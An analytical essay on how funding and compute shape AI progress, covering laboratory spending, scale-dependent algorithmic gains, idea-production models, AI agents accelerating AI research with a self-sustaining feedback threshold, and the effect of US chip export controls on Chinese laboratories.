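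Meta's record is better evidence about the effect of spending than about the effect of research compute, because in mid-2025 it probably used about half of its AI chips to choose advertisements and posts for its users. With an even split, its frontier laboratory would have had about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, a third fewer than OpenAI. Meta gave frontier AI much higher priority only late in 2025, when it offered leading researchers enormous pay and signed large contracts for outside computing, so its position a few months later is weak evidence of what that spending will achieve.

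xAI concentrated its chips on AI models, but it had less than half as many as OpenAI. Its Grok 3 shows how much compute a laboratory can spend without getting far ahead, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later for a few tens of millions of dollars. By renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, xAI gave up research capacity to a competitor with stronger models. That suggests it expected to gain less from the chips than Anthropic would, although the rent may be reason enough.

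A laboratory can keep up while spending less than its main competitor, as Anthropic has done. It spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Yet in late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored three points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index. Part of that lead arose because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

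These cases show that money does not guarantee the best model, but they are a weak test of whether more compute would help a given laboratory. If OpenAI's spending advantage had given it training runs 2.4 times as large, the extra compute would have added less than six ECI points, or four to five months of progress. Better methods can easily outweigh a difference of that size. Measuring the effect of a funding shortfall would require comparing Anthropic on its actual budget with Anthropic on a smaller one, which no comparison between companies can do.

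### Why the accounts differ

The study of 809 models attributed 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute, which seems hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated. The difference in dates cannot be the whole explanation, because the periods overlap. The study covers models released up to March 2025, and Kaplan's statement covers several years.

Later training is the explanation with the most direct support, at least for 2024 and 2025. The study's main results leave out reasoning models, and the Sonnet and o3 comparisons show large gains with almost no change in pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 per cent acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time the new methods gave about the same gains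 as larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. McCandlish's totals include reinforcement learning, so the gains in most Claude models released in 2026 did not require enormous final training runs. Later training explains less of the progress in 2026, when pretraining loss also fell quickly.

Errors in compute estimates probably explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic has now confirmed that outsiders overestimated the compute used for many Claude models. The 809-model study also relied on outside estimates, though its main conclusion held without the most doubtful ones.

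The total for a single run also leaves out most of a laboratory's R&D compute. A 10^26 FLOP run costs roughly $200 million, or 2 per cent of Anthropic's $9.7 billion R&D computing bill for the first half of 2026, so five such runs would account for about a tenth of the bill. Much of the rest pays for the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that Kaplan gives as reasons why compute remains so important. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore treats the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

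The spending figures show that laboratories spend heavily on research compute, but not that the better algorithms depended on it. A laboratory could have made the same discoveries with fewer experiments, or it could have needed nearly all of them. The figures do show that a shortage of money would mainly reduce other research computing rather than prevent large training runs. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of its R&D computing budget in the first half of 2026, it could still have paid for several runs of 10^26 FLOP, but it would have had to give up about $1 billion of other research computing.

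## Allowing for algorithmic progress that itself needs compute

A shortage of money would mostly reduce the compute that laboratories use for research, so the damage depends on how heavily algorithmic progress relies on compute. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Some methods also bring most of their benefit in large training runs, so a laboratory confined to small runs gains little from them.

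### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023. They started with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model's design to see what it contributes. They used a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas the older LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads them one after another. They varied five components, including the way the model represents word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

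Most of the changes, taken individually, made training less than twice as efficient. Together, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, they made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7. Other studies suggest further gains of about threefold from better data, 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens, and twofold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Multiplying these gains by the combined 7.9 gives about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

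The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × T^−0.093

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × T^−0.067

A Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as training compute grows, with scaling exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 respectively. To match the improvement that a Transformer gets from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24 times, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

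Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also matters more in large runs, because Kaplan's earlier rule was nearly as good in small runs but wasted more compute as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
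| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the explained gain, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a total gain of 6,930 times, also with close to 90 per cent from scale-dependent changes. The share is steadier than the total, which depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest. Even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also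 narrow the gap.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar division in a different way. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large runs, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large ones. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer, which they class as compute-dependent. They then tested several methods on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Together, the compute-independent methods made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and gave no net gain in the larger one.

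Sanderson and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent and estimate a sevenfold gain from them, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. The teams also emphasize different conclusions, with Sanderson and colleagues arguing that hardware limits cannot stop all progress and Gundlach and colleagues arguing that they may slow it substantially. Their measurements are compatible with both conclusions, because small runs offer real gains, but much smaller ones than large runs do.

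### What a laboratory with smaller runs would miss

At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied might have made training only about 20 times as efficient, which is 37 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. If training runs had stayed that small, about 63 per cent of the measured progress in methods would not have appeared, even if researchers had made every discovery on time. The loss is smaller than 88 per cent because the Transformer has some advantage even in small runs.

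A spending cut today would start from much larger runs, and no laboratory would go back to LSTMs. The slopes for Llama and Qwen already include the Transformer's advantage at scale, because all those models are Transformers, so a forecast that uses those slopes should not subtract it again. The slopes cannot include the gains from future methods that need larger runs than a laboratory can afford. Suppose a new method saves nothing at 10^26 FLOP but halves the compute needed at 10^27. A laboratory that expected to reach 10^27 but has to stay at 10^26 loses a twofold gain in efficiency as well as the extra compute.

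Past rates of progress are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because they depend on which older method is used for comparison. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer adopts mixture-of-experts Transformers and then changes only the size of its training runs. Its methods appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

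Their study ends in 2023, before the main gains from reinforcement learning. Some of those gains probably depend on scale too. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason might have been a waste of time.

### Most R&D compute goes to other work

Discovering an algorithmic improvement can also require compute. Finding Hoffmann's rule, for example, meant training more than 400 models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct Kaplan's advice partly because finding the mistake required many expensive training runs, and partly because the mistake mattered little until models became very large.

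Laboratories spend far more on such work than on the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, out of a total of $5 billion. That total comes from press reports of investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8 per cent.

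The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges implies a cost of roughly $400 million, which is most of the total for all final runs.

Two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they listed their shares. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses those figures as a check, comparing them with estimates for the companies' published models.

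| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, whose size the company has not published. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

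The other 90 per cent or so of OpenAI's R&D spending covered the search for better methods, but also synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is smaller than their share of the money. The division may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

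Suppose a laboratory with a similar division has 100 units of R&D compute, 10 for final runs and 90 for other research, and loses 30. If it leaves the final runs alone, compute for other research falls by a third. Even if it cancelled every final run, that compute would fall by 22 per cent.

### The idea-production equation

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for the growth of algorithmic efficiency shows what fewer experiments would do to progress. They adapted it from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth through research:

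dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, and β again measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute (E) doubles, efficiency (A) rises 2^λ times as fast. When λ is below 1, that is less than twice as fast, for example because experiments run at the same time duplicate one another.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

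More experiments raise this rate, and the difficulty of improving already good methods lowers it. The rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. On a logarithmic scale, E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Progress tends towards this rate. If methods improve faster than this, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve more slowly, the reverse happens and progress speeds up.

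Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With a ratio of 0.95, in the long run methods improve 3.7-fold a year if experimental compute grows fourfold a year, and 1.9-fold if it only doubles. If experimental compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

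When growth in experimental compute slows, algorithmic progress slows gradually. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and experimental compute has long grown fourfold a year but suddenly starts growing only twofold. Methods would still be improving 2.5-fold a year after one year and 2.2-fold after two. If λ and β both equalled 0.5, the long-run result would be the same, but the adjustment would take twice as long. An estimate that applies the new long-run rate of progress immediately will therefore overstate the early slowdown.

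The same ratio gives the eventual loss from a lasting cut in the level of compute. If experimental compute halves and then grows as before, efficiency ends up lower by a factor of 2^0.95 ≈ 1.9 than it would have been. If training compute halves too, effective compute ends up lower by a factor of about 3.9, compared with 2 from the training cut alone.

The ratio is only as accurate as the growth rates used to calculate it. If methods have improved tenfold a year rather than threefold while research inputs tripled, λ/β is 2.1. If some of the measured gain came from running old methods at larger scale, the ratio is lower. This uncertainty matters more if a laboratory cuts only experiments and leaves its final training runs unchanged than if it cuts both in the same proportion, because a proportional cut would also reduce the gains from scale.

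### Whether researchers can replace compute

The equation treats experimental compute as the only input to discovery. In practice, a laboratory with fewer chips could have its researchers choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add the number of researchers, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−s) × L^s)^λ

The paper sets the weight s, the researchers' share of the combined research input, at 0.67 and assumes that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. If growth in compute then halves while hiring continues, growth in time horizons falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because training compute still affects capability directly. Growth in algorithmic efficiency, taken by itself, would slow by only about 30 per cent. But if investors withdrew, laboratories would probably hire more slowly too, and if growth in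 staff also halved, growth in time horizons would fall by the full 50 per cent.

This version assumes that compute and researchers can replace each other moderately well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. A firm can replace one input with the other fairly easily if the elasticity is above 1, but needs them in nearly fixed proportions if it is near 0.

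Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and laboratories used much more of it per researcher. Comparing these trends directly gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for a shortage of compute.

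The other model assumes that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Under this assumption, the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and extra researchers are of almost no use without extra compute.

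The next table shows what this difference would mean for a cut. It assumes that researchers and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort left if compute halves | Research effort left if compute falls by 90% | Researchers needed to offset a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | No number is enough |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 2 times as many |
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 1.6 times as many |

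The effect of a halving is about the same whether the elasticity is 1 or 2.58. It matters much more whether the elasticity is close to 0, which the data are not good enough to determine. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI's other R&D compute was about nine times that of its final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio would distort both, especially the one near 0. The high estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute, and drops to 0.89 under a different method.

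Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and propose better tests. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of compute. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. AI agents complicate the question because they do researchers' work but need compute to do it.

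### Gains from better data

Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better mainly because it was trained on more data, which was also closer to the tasks people test. Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind. They combined publicly known training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times as efficient, rather than the 44 times expected if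 the two gains multiplied.

Their result does not contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured loss on a single collection of text and did not test changes in data. Better data can improve a model's answers to questions without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied to Millidge's post that their paper does not attribute the unexplained part of the gain to data.

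A run of 10^19 FLOP takes a single H100 about seven hours and costs around $20. If such small runs are a good guide to which data work best, a laboratory could keep improving its data through a severe shortage of compute. Patel and Han doubt that their figures apply to large models, which can learn from huge amounts of mediocre text and may do worse if strict filtering leaves so little text that they must train on it many times. They also note that much research on model design has made large runs possible, a benefit that does not appear in small runs.

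Some improvements in data depend more on money than on chips. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to produce and label training data, each have revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. A chip shortage would not reduce this spending, but a loss of funding could. Synthetic data, by contrast, takes compute to generate.

AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more naturally than scale-dependent methods do. If so, a cut in compute would slow progress less than the idea-production equation implies. But most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a selection only so far, so progress in data could slow even with full funding.

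### Whether scarcity would redirect research

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods that suit large training runs mainly because they had the chips for such runs. If so, estimates based on those methods exaggerate how much a cut in capital spending would harm AI progress.

Some evidence suggests that useful research can require little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Among innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year, while frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. A laboratory could therefore have kept up with these requirements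 by doubling its experimental compute each year.

But Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, and Gundlach and colleagues found that one change produced most of the gain, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress. Inventing a method also takes less compute than finding out whether it works at full scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. With less compute for large tests, a laboratory would either adopt more methods that fail or overlook some that would have worked.

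Laboratories also have strong reasons to save compute even when money is plentiful, because any saving lets them train a better model with the same chips. Anson Ho suspects that large gains at a fixed scale are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them already. Redirecting research toward saving compute could still soften a long shortage, and Chinese laboratories are a partial test of how much. It would help less in the first months after a sudden cut, before researchers had found and tested new methods.

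## Allowing for AI systems that do AI research

Laboratories increasingly use AI agents to do researchers' work, which could make progress depend either less or more on spending. Agents can discover better methods without anyone buying new chips, but they also run on chips and need more of them to test their ideas.

### Agents can save compute but also use it

Finding better methods has always taken skilled people, who are scarce and slow to hire. A laboratory with spare chips can start more copies of an AI agent almost at once, and each new model it trains can improve all of them. If it lost funding, it might keep up its research with fewer staff and direct its agents to look for ways to use less compute.

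OpenAI's use of agents grew very quickly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $14 in late March, according to the investor Tunguz. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026) put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. Running time and spending do not measure useful work, but they show that agents have become a significant use of compute.

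As agents replace people, compute makes up more of the total research input. With Whitfill and colleagues' weight of 67 per cent for human researchers, halving compute lowers research effort by 20 per cent. If agents took over most of the human work, and compute for experiments and agents carried 90 per cent of the weight, halving compute would lower research effort by 46 per cent.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. A recent episode suggests that compute already limits research. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for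 the chips, although the figures do not measure how valuable that work was.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better methods make AI systems more capable, more capable systems make research more productive, and more productive research improves methods faster. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Otherwise, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas eventually slows progress down.

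The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the idea-production equation, which gives the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each one per cent of extra research effort. The product measures the strength of the loop. If it is 0.5, a one per cent improvement in methods makes research productive enough to add another 0.5 per cent, which adds 0.25 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink each round and total 2 per cent, twice the original improvement. If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

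Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. For the last term they use the 6.5 ECI points that an e-fold increase in training compute adds, assuming that better methods raise capability just as more compute does. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means that a model one ECI point better must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over those 16 points, that gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

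The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and that research effort rises less than researchers' productivity because research also needs experiments. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That increase is only about 3 per cent per ECI point if the frontier advanced at its average pace of 13 to 16 points a year.

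But the average could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this gain is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. The next table shows how it changes with a lower ECI response, which the *Rosetta Stone* data support, and with a return to research of 2.1, the value implied by a tenfold annual gain from better methods.

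| Return to research | ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| 2.1 | 4.5 | 11% |

With the higher return to research and the original ECI response, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already exceed the threshold. But the return may be lower than 2.1, because that value assumes research inputs triple each year. They have recently grown faster than that if one counts the compute that runs agents.

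Another way to estimate the gain is to use agents' share of R&D spending. One extra ECI point helps research roughly as much as 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, agents' contribution to research effort is proportional to their share of R&D spending. If agents accounted for a fifth of that spending, one extra point would raise research effort by 3 to 6 per cent. For the rise to reach 15 per cent, they would have to account for at least half. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running research agents.

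Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that stage can make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where a laboratory can check results cheaply, as with code that runs models faster, and less with designing new models, because new designs are expensive to test.

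### Measured speed-ups inside laboratories

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other factors contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

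Other reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments and agents may still have contributed. Reasoning models are a weaker explanation. Epoch AI finds that they improve two to three times as fast as other models, but developers had been releasing them for about a year by October 2025, so METR's comparison period already includes much of their effect.

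METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the study most relevant to whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration.

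A doubling of the pace does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a strength of only 0.42 would eventually produce that increase, because 1/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 1.7. But this calculation assumes that the pace has settled. A loop above the threshold would also double the pace at some point, and the pace would then keep rising. A further increase without faster growth in compute would therefore be evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

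A doubling does imply that AI has made researchers much more than twice as productive. If better methods supply half of all progress and training compute grows at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding methods, and experimental compute also grows at its old pace, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the present increase is about tenfold.

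Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models, which fits this guess. The figure also suggests that compute already limits much of what agents could contribute, since a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. The reports do not clearly show that the gain per ECI point is rising. The reported gain rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in the autumn. Anthropic would have gained 12 to 15 ECI points in that time at METR's estimated pace, so the increase comes to about 8 per cent per point. The comparison is crude because the two figures come from different surveys.

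Output figures support a smaller but substantial gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that, if code quality has not changed, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

OpenAI's agents are much better at some parts of research than others. Udinmwen reports that they complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. But they fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference. More efficient inference would be especially useful to a laboratory short of chips, because the laboratory could serve the same customers and run the same agents with less hardware. People also still have to guide the agents. According to OpenAI, a researcher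 intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any other time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have made this possible, but the company's compute also grew a great deal. Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration in its research, so the speed-up at Anthropic may depend on Anthropic's models and ways of working, or on how each company measures progress.

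### The loop through revenue

Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this economic loop separately because it works even if AI does no research. The extra money improves models directly, through larger training runs and more data, and indirectly, through more experiments and research agents. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these two routes and the research loop add up to more than 1.

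They have not yet estimated the total, but a rough calculation suggests that revenue matters about as much as automated research. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year. If better models caused all of that growth while the frontier advanced by 13 to 16 ECI points, each point raised revenue by 7 to 9 per cent. At 6.5 points per e-fold of compute, the route through training compute has a strength of about 0.5. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the route through experiments and agents adds about 0.3. Adding the 0.56 from automated research brings the total to about 1.4, above the threshold. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total is about 1.

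This calculation probably overstates the loop's strength, because it assumes that laboratories can quickly buy more chips without driving up the price and that their spending rises in proportion to their revenue. Cunningham and colleagues also expect large economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop. Revenue may also grow more slowly than it has so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks that Anthropic has been driving an acceleration in the industry's revenue, but that Anthropic's growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

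The economic loop can make a funding cut worse, because a laboratory that loses investment trains a weaker model, earns less from it, and can then afford less compute for the next one. The loop can also protect a laboratory whose sales already cover its computing costs, as Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026. If investors withdrew, that laboratory could keep paying for its existing compute and use revenue to expand, though more slowly, as long as its customers stayed.

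### A funding cut on either side of the threshold

The effect of a cut depends on whether it stops a laboratory's stock of chips from growing or takes some of those chips away. Suppose a laboratory's methods are improving threefold a year when all its outside inputs stop growing, including its staff and its compute for training, experiments and agents. With λ and β both equal to 1, the annual improvement in its methods then changes as follows:

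| Strength of the research loop | At the freeze | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 (the threshold) | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.2 | 3-fold | 4.1-fold | 7.1-fold |

Below the threshold, AI research softens the slowdown, but sustained progress still requires growing inputs. Above it, methods improve faster every year even if the laboratory adds no chips. If Anthropic's loop has a strength of about 0.5, a refusal by investors to fund further expansion would still slow its progress considerably. If the strength is 1.2, the same refusal would have little effect on how fast Anthropic's methods improve, though the company would lose the direct gains from larger training runs.

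Losing chips slows progress on both sides of the threshold. If the same laboratory permanently lost half of its research inputs, it would make discoveries half as fast at any given level of efficiency. An improvement that would have taken one year would take two, even with a loop strength of 1.2. If the laboratory also had less compute for training, its models would be weaker and help less with research, lengthening the delay.

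If inputs fall and then resume their old growth, a loop below the threshold doesn't change the eventual delay. Without help from AI, a lasting halving of training compute and all research inputs eventually leaves effective compute at a quarter of what it would have been. With a loop strength of 0.5, it ends up at a sixteenth, but it also grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. In both cases, the eventual delay equals the time the laboratory's inputs take to double.

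A laboratory above the threshold would therefore no longer need to increase its spending, but it would still have to pay for the compute it uses. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's R&D computing costs nearly $20 billion a year. If a loss of funding forced the company to give up rented chips, or to move them from research to serving paying customers, its research would slow even if its models could improve themselves.

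## Testing the estimates on Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

The estimates so far come mostly from laboratories whose compute kept growing. Chinese laboratories provide a test of the estimates when compute is scarce, because since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips they can buy. If capability depends heavily on compute, their models should trail American ones by the number of months predicted from the size of the shortage.

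The chip restrictions are an imperfect experiment. They had gaps, and Chinese laboratories can learn from the American ones they are trying to match. There is also no useful earlier period for comparison, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first restrictions. Nobody knows how Chinese chatbots would have compared with American ones if their developers had been free to buy any chip.

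### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The controls limit the performance of the chips that companies may sell to China, and Nvidia twice designed weaker chips to comply. The sales figures in this table come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026.

| Date | Change in American policy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and other chips with high arithmetic and connection speeds | Nvidia sells about 240,000 A800s and H800s, which have slower connections, in a year |
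| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 and tightens the limits on arithmetic speed | Nvidia sells about 1.5 million H20s, which have about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | Chinese companies have more reason to smuggle chips |
| July and December 2025 | Agrees to allow the H20 again, and then the stronger H200 | H200 orders are still unconfirmed in spring 2026 |
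| May 2026 | Requires licences for Chinese-owned buyers outside China | New purchases for overseas data centres become harder |

The last entry is based on *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the venture capital firm Wing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies could generally still use restricted chips in overseas data centres as of April 2026. The United States later added export rules, which freed some of the capacity that lowered chip rents in November.

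The H800 roughly matched the H100 in arithmetic speed, so the shortage of computing power began only in late 2023. It affected training more than everyday use, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic but has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving users.

### The size of the shortage

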